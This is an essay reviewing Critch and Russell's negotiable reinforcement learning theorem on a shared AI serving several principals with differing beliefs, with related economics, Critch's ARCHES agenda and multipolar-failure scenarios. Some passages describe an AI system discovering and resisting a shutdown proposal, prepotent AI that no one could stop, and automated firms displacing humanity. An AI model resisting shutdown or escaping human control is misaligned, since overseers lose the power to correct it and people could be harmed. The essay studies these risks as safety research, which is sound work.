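There is also little hope of making the rule proof against lying while keeping it Pareto optimal. Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, studied rules that use people's reported tastes and beliefs to choose a plan covering every possible state of the world. They required that nobody ever gain by lying and that the outcome in each state not be wasteful. Every rule that meets these requirements gives somebody their favourite outcome in each state, so it can never choose a compromise, even one worth 99% of the best outcome to everyone. Therefore, apart from dictatorship,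 no rule that is proof against lying is always ex ante Pareto optimal. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, uses the later published version of this work to show that no rule that treats everyone alike can be proof against lying and also always choose a plan that is everyone's favourite when one exists.

These results cover rules that must work for any tastes and beliefs, so they might not apply to a machine that deals only with cake. Letting the principals pay each other, which these rules don't allow, would also help.

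### What the first paper leaves open

In the first paper, more than a year before the reviews, Critch listed honest reporting fifth among six open problems ranked by difficulty. He noted that principals might distort their beliefs, or exaggerate their BATNAs to win a higher starting weight.

The two he thought easiest concern BATNAs. The theorem describes all Pareto optimal policies, including those that one of the principals would reject, and a choice of starting weights doesn't always determine a single policy. Suppose Alice's starting weight in the cake example is exactly 2/11. After a red cake, the machine can maximize the weighted sum either by giving her all of it or by splitting it. If she gets all of it, she and Bob each expect 27; if they split it, she expects 18 and Bob 29. If Alice's BATNA is worth 20, she will accept only the first policy. Critch suggested adjusting the utility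 functions very slightly, so that the polygon's straight edges become curves and each pair of weights gives a single point.

The third problem was trade in information, in which Alice gives up some weight to learn what Bob has seen. Critch had no procedure for this. One idea was to write each principal's beliefs as a function of the other's and look for a stable pair, but there may be several. The fourth problem was that people can't write down their utility functions, and probably can't write down their priors either, so the machine would have to learn them, perhaps while its owners were trying to teach it.

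In Critch's view, the hardest problem is that a real machine is part of the world it acts on, whereas a POMDP treats the two as separate. Somebody could copy or simulate such a machine, and Critch warned that without a better theory the parties might unknowingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

The 2017 papers assume that beliefs are common knowledge, which also keeps the problem of honest reporting out of the theorem, since Alice can't pretend to hold other beliefs if Bob already knows hers. The 2018 paper states the assumption only for the policy, although its cake example still treats the principals' beliefs as common knowledge. In the interview, Critch called common knowledge of people's beliefs "very unrealistic for the real world". Without it, the machine has to rely on what Alice and Bob report, and both have a reason to say 50/50.

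## The 2020 argument: is it fair that wrong beliefs cost a principal its say?

Critch told Filan that the theorem is partly a negative result, because the process it describes can lead to bad outcomes. People may agree to an ex ante Pareto optimal policy because it lets them bet against each other, and those who started with wrong beliefs then lose. Critch sees this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. He didn't claim to know the right balance, but he didn't rule out that someone will find it.

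Critch's example was the podcast itself. Suppose he knows little about the recording software and agrees to use it because he assumes the company handles data carefully, as most software companies do. Filan knows that this company respects nobody's privacy. They record, and Critch later learns that somebody has recovered his neighbours' conversations from faint sounds in the audio. The false belief that led him to agree has also harmed him. The recording settles only one bet of this kind, but a shared AI would settle one at every step.

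The example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because Filan is hiding what he knows, while the principals in the 2017 papers know each other's beliefs. The cake example fits better, because Alice and Bob know that they disagree about its colour and bet anyway.

The cake example also shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose each principal's BATNA is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30, independently of the other's. An even split is worth 20 to each, so both sign with probability of about 44%. Each expects 27 from the bet, so both sign with probability 81%, but the bet always leaves one of them with no cake.

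Filan asked how the paper might make the world worse. Critch imagined someone taking the formula and simply running it. Everyone would gladly sign up because the plan looks great according to their own beliefs, and some of them would then do very badly. He thought this was unlikely, but perhaps the most likely way for the paper to do serious harm.

### Is the stock market a precedent?

Filan suggested that society already tolerates something similar in stock markets. Traders who know more about a share's future value have an edge, yet the markets last, and most participants seem to prefer them to the alternatives. Critch didn't concede that people are broadly okay with this. He compared the claim to telling a room of 30 people that everyone is clearly happy to meet at 6 a.m. Many object, but each stays silent because they don't know that the others object too.

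Critch cited Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement with the slogan "We are the 99%", as evidence of a revolt. If 1% of people can best predict where resources will go, they can use that advantage to get most of the resources. Critch also saw some good in a system that rewards effort spent on prediction, and said he wouldn't abolish the stock market. Filan pointed out that people who know little about individual companies can buy an index fund, which holds the whole market, and get reasonably wealthy by waiting. Critch replied that they won't become billionaires that way.

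Economic theory makes the comparison surprisingly exact. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders with different beliefs who exchange a single good over an endless series of dates. Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible course of events. Every competitive outcome is then Pareto optimal by the traders' own beliefs, and in every Pareto optimal allocation the quantity

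λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · Pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′(cᵢ)

is the same for every trader i at date t. Here λᵢ is the trader's welfare weight, and βᵢ is a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one period later. Pᵢ(h) is the probability that the trader's beliefs gave to everything that has happened so far, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to the trader of consuming slightly more. As in Critch's formula, the starting weight gets multiplied by the probability of the observed history. A trader who thought that history unlikely ends up consuming little. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on this work, compares the markets with a central planner who collects everyone's goods and hands them out, which is very close to a shared machine.

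Blume and Easley also work out which traders survive. Each trader has a survival index, the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption falls towards zero. With equal discount factors, the less accurate trader vanishes. But a less accurate trader can survive by being more patient, so Filan had a point about waiting. Suppose red cakes turn up on 60% of days, and Alice always gives red a 60% chance while Bob always gives it 50%. Bob's error lowers his index by about 0.02. If his daily discount factor is 0.99 and Alice's is 0.96, Alice vanishes although her forecasts are right.

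If Bob learns the share of red days as he goes, Alice's lead still grows, but only in rough proportion to the square root of the number of days. Similarly, Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) finds that markets select even among Bayesian learners, favoring those with fewer unknowns to learn.

Critch guesses that nobody had proved his theorem before 2017 because work on disagreement mostly looks at a single moment. This doesn't hold for economics, where Blume and Easley trace their own results back to a 1992 paper. The related-work section in Critch and Russell omits this literature.

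The POMDP version adds actions that change the world and what the machine will observe next, whereas Blume and Easley's traders divide up a supply of goods that they can't affect. Principals can disagree about what an action would do, and they can care about outcomes that nobody can divide, such as whether there is a war.

Losses are also less severe in real stock markets than in the model, where traders can pledge all their future income. An investor who loses everything on the stock market still earns wages next month. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, traders with more accurate beliefs don't always win. A principal who has lost nearly all its weight has no wages to start again with, so the fact that stock markets have lasted is weak evidence that people would tolerate a machine that follows the theorem.

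### When agreement is spurious

Some economists reject ex ante Pareto optimality itself as a standard when beliefs differ. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight, so the duel is an improvement by the ex ante standard. But if both used the same probability of who wins, their expected utilities would add up to −4, whatever that probability was. Gilboa and his coauthors conclude that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel.

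The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had named this problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015. Unanimity is spurious when people agree on a choice only because their differences in taste and belief cancel out. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a rich, modern one. Half of them dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The other half love it and expect the bridge to change very little. Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge, and the only reasons available contradict each other. He concludes only that the unanimous vote is no argument for the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

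Blume and Easley themselves later joined the critics. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) call ex ante Pareto optimality an inappropriate measure of welfare unless everyone has the same beliefs. They prove, for a model like the one above, that if two traders disagree and both consume something, an ex ante Pareto optimal allocation can't also be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. They then simulate restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits, to see when these leave people better off. In a shared machine, a minimum weight for each principal might have a similar effect, but it would sacrifice ex ante Pareto optimality.

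### Two tests, applied to the cake

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a stricter test for whether a change is an improvement. As usual, everyone affected must prefer the change given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would lead them all to prefer the change.

The cake bet fails this test when the alternative is an even split. If p is the probability of red, Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3. Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below 1/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions. Moving from the bet to the split also fails, because both principals prefer the bet given their own beliefs. The test therefore ranks neither option above the other, and it doesn't justify switching from whichever one the principals start with.

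Whether the bet passes the test depends on the alternative. If the alternative is no cake at all, the bet passes, because at p = 1/2 each principal expects 15 instead of nothing. Critch's podcast would also have passed, because both he and Filan would still have wanted to record if Filan had shared Critch's optimism about the software. Gilboa and colleagues intend to allow deals of this kind, such as one between a founder who thinks her company is 90% likely to succeed and an investor who puts the chance at 30% but can afford the risk. So the test can reject bets, but it doesn't protect somebody who is merely misinformed.

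It also allows any shared belief, however far-fetched. The paper acknowledges that a proposal that would otherwise fail can pass if somebody adds to the model a possible state in which the proposal brings everyone eternal bliss. The backers of a powerful AI system could easily describe such a state.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it did, while Wilson thought the chance was only 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

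The paper calls an outcome belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. A belief is reasonable if it is a weighted average of the beliefs of the people involved. For the cake, that includes every probability of red from 10% to 90%.

The cake bet is inefficient in this sense. These are the expected utilities at three of those probabilities:

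| Probability of red | The bet | A better alternative that ignores colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Alice 27, Bob 3 | 70% chance that Alice gets it all, otherwise split: Alice 27, Bob 6 |
| 50% | Alice 15, Bob 15 | Always split: Alice 20, Bob 20 |
| 10% | Alice 3, Bob 27 | 70% chance that Bob gets it all, otherwise split: Alice 6, Bob 27 |

When each principal's chance of winning the bet is between 1/3 and 2/3, both do better with the even split. Outside that range, some lottery gives the likelier winner as much as the bet does and doubles the other's expected payoff. The even split is efficient at every probability, so it does better than the bet by this criterion.

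That verdict overrules both Alice and Bob, and Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is paternalistic. They justify it by assuming the planner knows that some people have distorted beliefs, for example because they overreact to news. They set aside disagreements that come from different priors, the kind Critch mostly relies on. The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the disagreement, but it is harder to justify overruling people who have made no mistake in reasoning.

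### Sharing information and pooling beliefs

Critch's own remedy was for the principals to share what they know. He said a system should leave people's preferences alone, but people can change each other's beliefs by sharing information, a possibility he called "completely missing from the paper". He wants mechanisms that let the institutions governing powerful AI share information, perhaps with a small payment to whoever had it first. He could even imagine informed trade becoming a right, as education is. Filan objected that sharing could be very difficult, because much knowledge is hard to put into words. For example, Critch knew from a lifetime of conversations what he would be like on a podcast, but couldn't easily have passed that on.

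Mongin has an example in which sharing works very well. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own. Both draw white. When asked whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even, each says it is probably odd, since the other person probably drew black. Once they hear each other's answers, both can work out that it is even. Any average of their first opinions would still have been that it was probably odd.

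But sharing can also make cooperation less likely. If Alice and Bob talked until they agreed about the cake, no policy could offer both of them more than 20, and the chance that both would sign in the earlier example would drop from 81% to at most 44%. Critch similarly said of the podcast that if he had known the truth about the software, he might not have taken part, and that this might have been the right outcome.

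A principal may also have no reason to share information. If Alice has peeked and knows that the cake is red, she gets all of it by keeping quiet and taking the bet, so no offer of cake could leave her better off. Sharing later, while the machine is running, would not by itself restore anyone's weight, because the theorem's policy keeps using Bob's initial beliefs, updated only by what the machine observes. The contract would need a term that makes later information count.

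Another option is to pool the beliefs inside the machine. In the paper with the duel, Gilboa and colleagues require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone in it is, but only if everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its belief is a weighted average of theirs. A machine built this way would keep the utility weights fixed, but Bayes' rule would shift the average belief towards whoever had predicted best. Alice's forecast of the colour of tomorrow's cake could prevail without giving her a greater claim to the cake. Pooling beliefs isn't ex ante Pareto optimal, although it looks like a fairer way to reward accuracy, because both principals would rather have the bet.

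Two papers from 2025 show that pooling isn't simple either. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who worries that everybody's model of the world is wrong in some way. The opening example is a policymaker who must regulate AI while experts disagree about whether it will cure diseases or cause human extinction. Under one natural set of conditions, a planner who wants a decision that holds up against such errors adopts one person's belief rather than any average of people's beliefs.

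Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even between people who have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. Suppose two politicians agree only that the probability of some event is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give one of them 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse for the other. The reform has an expected payoff of 10 for the first politician if the probability is 80%, and for the second if it is 20%, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Yet at every probability, their expected payoffs add up to −40. So principals who have shared all their evidence can still agree for incompatible reasons, if the evidence leaves a wide enough range of probabilities open. Kurata and Nakamura suggest respecting such agreement only where people's tastes don't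 conflict.

### Principals who can walk away

Most of these proposals assume a society, planner or regulator that can decline to endorse what the parties want. Two nations negotiating over an AI system have no such authority over them. They can build separate systems instead, as Critch warned, and each will judge a proposed shared system by its own beliefs, including those an economist would call distorted.

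Suppose Alice and Bob each have a BATNA worth 22. Both will reject an even split, which is worth 20 to each, and no policy could give both of them 22 under any shared belief. The bet keeps them cooperating because each expects 27 from it. Their BATNAs may be high because of the same overconfidence that produces duels. Two nations that are each 85% sure of winning an arms race may both prefer to race, and a contract that lets them bet on their disagreement could be the only one they both like better. This is the best argument for bet-settling, but it depends on how bad the alternative to cooperating is. If both BATNAs are below 20, an even split would be enough to secure cooperation, and the bet would only add unfairness.

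The argument is also weaker when principals act for other people. In the no-betting paper, Gilboa and colleagues can imagine somebody defending a person's right to bet on their own beliefs, just as people may follow their own tastes, but not a pension fund's right to bet its members' savings. A government that bets its citizens' influence over a powerful machine on its own forecasts is in much the same position, and many of those citizens may never have shared the forecasts.

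## From 2020 to 2026: Critch's case for AI with many stakeholders, and what followed

Near the end of the interview, Critch told Filan that he had more free time because he had just finished "a giant document". He didn't name it, but judging by its size and date, it was probably *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), which came out six months before the episode. Critch had spent about two years on it. He and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, ask how AI could lead to human extinction and describe 29 research directions that might help prevent it. Sharing one AI system among several people is part of that problem.

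### Why one person and one system are not enough

Critch and Krueger start with what they call prepotent AI. A system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all wanted to. Such a system needn't be smarter than people at everything. A virus can kill a large animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Machines already work on Mars, but people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and other conditions, so most drastic changes to the Earth would be fatal to us. Critch and Krueger leave open how hard it would be to make a prepotent system safe.

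"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes people's use of AI as delegation, and classifies it by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. One person using one system is single/single delegation. Several people sharing one system, the situation in Critch's theorem, is multi/single. The other two kinds are single/multi and multi/multi. An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person.

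In every case, people need three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the first two fail, for example by shutting the system down.

Most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful system won't stay single/single for long. Outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own.

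Critch and Krueger cite precedents on both sides of whether people would then manage without new technical methods. The hopeful one is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The worrying one is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which competing automated traders contributed. They don't say which precedent AI will follow, but argue that it is wise to prepare before a crisis. That is hard to dispute, but a researcher can't work out from it how much effort to take away from the single/single problem.

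### Several people, one system

Twelve of the 29 directions concern single/single delegation and only five concern multi/single. The first is privacy for a committee that oversees an AI system, so that a member can propose shutting it down without the system finding out and resisting. The second is almost the opposite: teaching the system to model the committee's deliberations so that it can fill in gaps in its instructions.

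The third is a service for settling disagreements about facts. Critch and Krueger imagine two teams, each convinced that its approach to AI is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could get them to agree on who would probably win a race, they could merge and give the likely winner slightly more influence. Unlike in the theorem, the teams settle their disagreement before the machine runs, and the extra influence goes to the team with the better BATNA, which may not be the better forecaster.

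NRL belongs to the fourth direction, finding plans that people can accept when they still hold different beliefs after talking. Critch and Krueger suggest Harsanyi's weights for differences in preferences and cite the 2017 theorem by Critch and Russell for differences in beliefs.

Critch and Krueger's own requirements fit badly with the theorem. They write that stakeholders may need reassurance that nobody will exploit them for revealing misconceptions, but a machine that follows the theorem takes weight away from Bob if he honestly reports a mistaken belief. They also worry that people who can make plans without agreeing on the facts may stop caring whether their beliefs are accurate. The theorem helps a little with this because it gives Bob a reason to check his beliefs before he signs, though not afterwards, since the machine goes on using the beliefs he signed with.

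The fifth direction is to give each stakeholder direct control over part of the system, perhaps including the power to shut it down. In the cake example, this would undo the bet. Suppose the cake is red and the machine is about to give all of it to Alice. If Bob can shut the machine down, he loses nothing by threatening to, because he is getting no cake anyway. Alice would rather have half than none, so she agrees to split it. If the cake is green, the roles are reversed. Both principals can foresee this, so each expects 20 from the contract instead of 27.

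There is a similar conflict over risk. Critch and Krueger hope that shared control will make AI safer, because if one group were willing to risk everybody's lives for its political agenda, another would object. But the machine in the theorem evaluates the danger to Alice using Alice's beliefs and the danger to Bob using Bob's, so Bob's warnings lose influence as his weight shrinks. Alice may have gained her weight by forecasting ordinary events, such as the colour of cakes, which tells us little about whether she is right about extinction. If she is wrong, the machine will observe this too late to give Bob his weight back.

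Critch and Krueger warn that shared control has its own risks. Institutions that work together can fall into groupthink or become so dependent on each other that they fail together. Companies that share control of AI might also collude against the public, so such arrangements would have to respect antitrust law.

### Rating the research

Three weeks before the AXRP episode, Critch drew practical conclusions from this work in a forum post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored ten fields by how much new contributions to them would help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and he called the scores entirely subjective.

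| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conditions unlike those in training | No human, one system | 1/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | Single/single | 1/10 |
| Reinforcement learning with several systems | No human, several systems | 2/10 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | No human, one system | 3/10 |
| Minimizing side effects | Single/single | 4/10 |
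| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8/10 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8/10 |

Robustness and preference learning score low partly because companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on them. Critch thinks progress on robustness mostly lets companies release products sooner and does little to make those products safer at release.

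Critch gives higher scores to fields that could help governments regulate AI. A company can resist a rule by saying that nobody knows how to comply with it, but that excuse is weaker if researchers have already published a method. So he wants computer scientists to guess what the public will demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start solving those problems now.

Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, is the field on the list closest to NRL. Critch expects companies to sell AI that reliably serves individual users, since hoarding it would lose them money and goodwill. He thinks that once such systems are everywhere, society will change too fast for people to follow, and algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms. He doesn't want to leave the design of this governance to future AI, because people who haven't studied the questions couldn't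 tell whether its answers were reasonable. He also thinks existing legal norms are much better than what many computer scientists would replace them with.

### Is the problem with one user more urgent?

Several readers thought Critch had his priorities wrong. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano restated the usual case for single/single work. AI systems may pursue things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are far more competent than people. Developers can make this less likely by better controlling what their systems are trying to do. Christiano then asked what else computer scientists needed to solve, since a firm or government could use aligned AI much as a person can, and AI systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone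 could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

Another commenter, Nisan, pointed out that multi/single methods may depend on single/single ones. You may need to know how to build a machine that does what one person wants before you can build one that helps two people draw up a contract. This applies to NRL, whose theorem specifies which weighted sum a Pareto optimal machine maximizes but assumes that engineers can make a machine maximize it.

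Critch replied a few months later that giving everyone an AI that serves them faithfully would be like "turning up the volume" on each person's power to act, and wouldn't make society as a whole any healthier. People might fight over what the systems were doing and whether they were fair. He wanted AI to fit into society from the start, by which he meant that outsiders could see it was beneficial and fair. By then, he assigned the largest share of his probability of extinction to causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

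This is a good reason to think that single/single alignment isn't enough, but a weaker reason to score preference learning at 1/10. Even if most of the risk lies elsewhere, the remainder could be large. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had estimated a 10% chance that AI pursuing the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He was more optimistic than Critch that existing institutions would handle the other risks.

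Filan objected that Critch wrote as if public demands for accountability were good by default, even though regulation often protects established companies from new competitors. Critch said he valued Europe's data protection law mainly because it had begun to let the public weigh in on what technology companies may build. He added that people fight less when things are fairer. He cared more that AI researchers were thinking about fairness at all than about whether they had found the best definition.

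### From shared machines to a whole economy

Critch had been criticizing the focus on alignment without giving concrete stories of how people might die out. In March 2021 he supplied some in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms start trading mainly with each other, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs no people. Their goods are so cheap that it is difficult to show in court that the firms do any harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

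In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, the banks automate as well, but the ending is the same. Critch argues that competition drives the process, whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down or realigning one company might achieve little if its competitors take its place. He recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete.

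Critics asked why a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would destroy what the shareholders need to live. The firm could automate and trade as efficiently as its rivals, then spend the proceeds on its owners. The story needs a further reason why this would fail, perhaps that each firm's pollution harms everybody while the profit goes to its own shareholders. That would be a failure of cooperation between principals, which better single/single alignment wouldn't fix.

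In 2023 Critch and Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorted by who is responsible. The first category is harm from technology that many people created but nobody in particular is accountable for, as in the production web. Two more cover AI whose effects are bigger or worse than its makers expected. The rest cover makers' wilful indifference to harm, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states. Critch and Krueger had begun their classification by asking, similarly, whether a single team was mainly responsible for building the dangerous system.

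By October 2024 Critch was considerably gloomier. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence before the end of 2029 at 80%. He gave a 35% probability to extinction through loss of control over AI. He separately considered extinction through industrial dehumanization, his term for the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He gave a 44% probability to this process unfolding between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He expected a growing and increasingly powerful minority of people to accept that outcome.

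His remedy was to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, such as healthcare, so that powerful businesses would have a financial interest in keeping humans alive. He described this as "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", with people as the special interest group and machines as the competition. Four years earlier, Filan had given regulatory capture as an example of what can go wrong with regulation. One reader asked how people could maintain this arrangement without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. This is a serious problem for the plan, since Critch fears that people will lose that power.

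Critch was acting on the idea himself. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Andrew Critch*, he has been full-time chief executive of Encultured AI, which now operates as HealthcareAgents, since spring 2022, and spends about a day a week on research at Berkeley. He still has doubts about relying on single/single alignment. But in 2020 he hoped that better methods for sharing control would help, and by 2024 he was spending most of his time on changing which industries survive.

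### What became of negotiable reinforcement learning

In the interview, Critch told Filan that interest in NRL had come in "little pockets", from scattered individuals but no whole lab. He thought people found it hard to stay motivated when their colleagues were working on something else. He hoped a group would now form around what he called "machine implementable social choice".

Later research on AI with several principals has often focused on how people's preferences differ. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Russell and colleagues study a machine that tries to maximize the total payoff of several people without knowing their preferences. The people first do some work themselves, and the machine learns what they like by watching. They may be tempted to mislead it, but they can do so only by choosing work that suits them less well.

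Suppose that by pretending, Alice loses 1 unit of utility for each day she works and gains 3 for each day the machine works. She does better to be honest only if she works more than three days for every day the machine works. This is an elegant answer to NRL's problem of honest reporting, but it suits a modest household robot better than a very powerful AI, which would do nearly all the work. It also doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. If Alice digs on the left side of a field, she may like that side better or think the treasure is there.

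Conitzer and colleagues (2024), again including Russell, extended the subject to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people disagree. The paper argues that social choice theory can help decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. This is close to the programme Critch recommended in 2020. Ratings are ambiguous in the same way as Alice's digging, because someone may mark an answer down because they find it unpleasant or because they think it is false. Neither paper has the machine shift weight towards the people whose beliefs turn out to predict best.

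### Sharing between states

Filan asked whether social choice theory had a good record of getting people to cooperate. Critch said it mostly did not. During the Cold War, he said, the RAND Corporation commissioned Aumann, Thomas Schelling and others to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament, and by their own account they failed. He hoped that powerful AI would draw talented people back to the problem.

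So far, states have discussed AI with each other but have not moved towards owning it jointly. The United States and China have held official talks on AI, including in Geneva in May 2024, but these give neither country any control over the other's systems.
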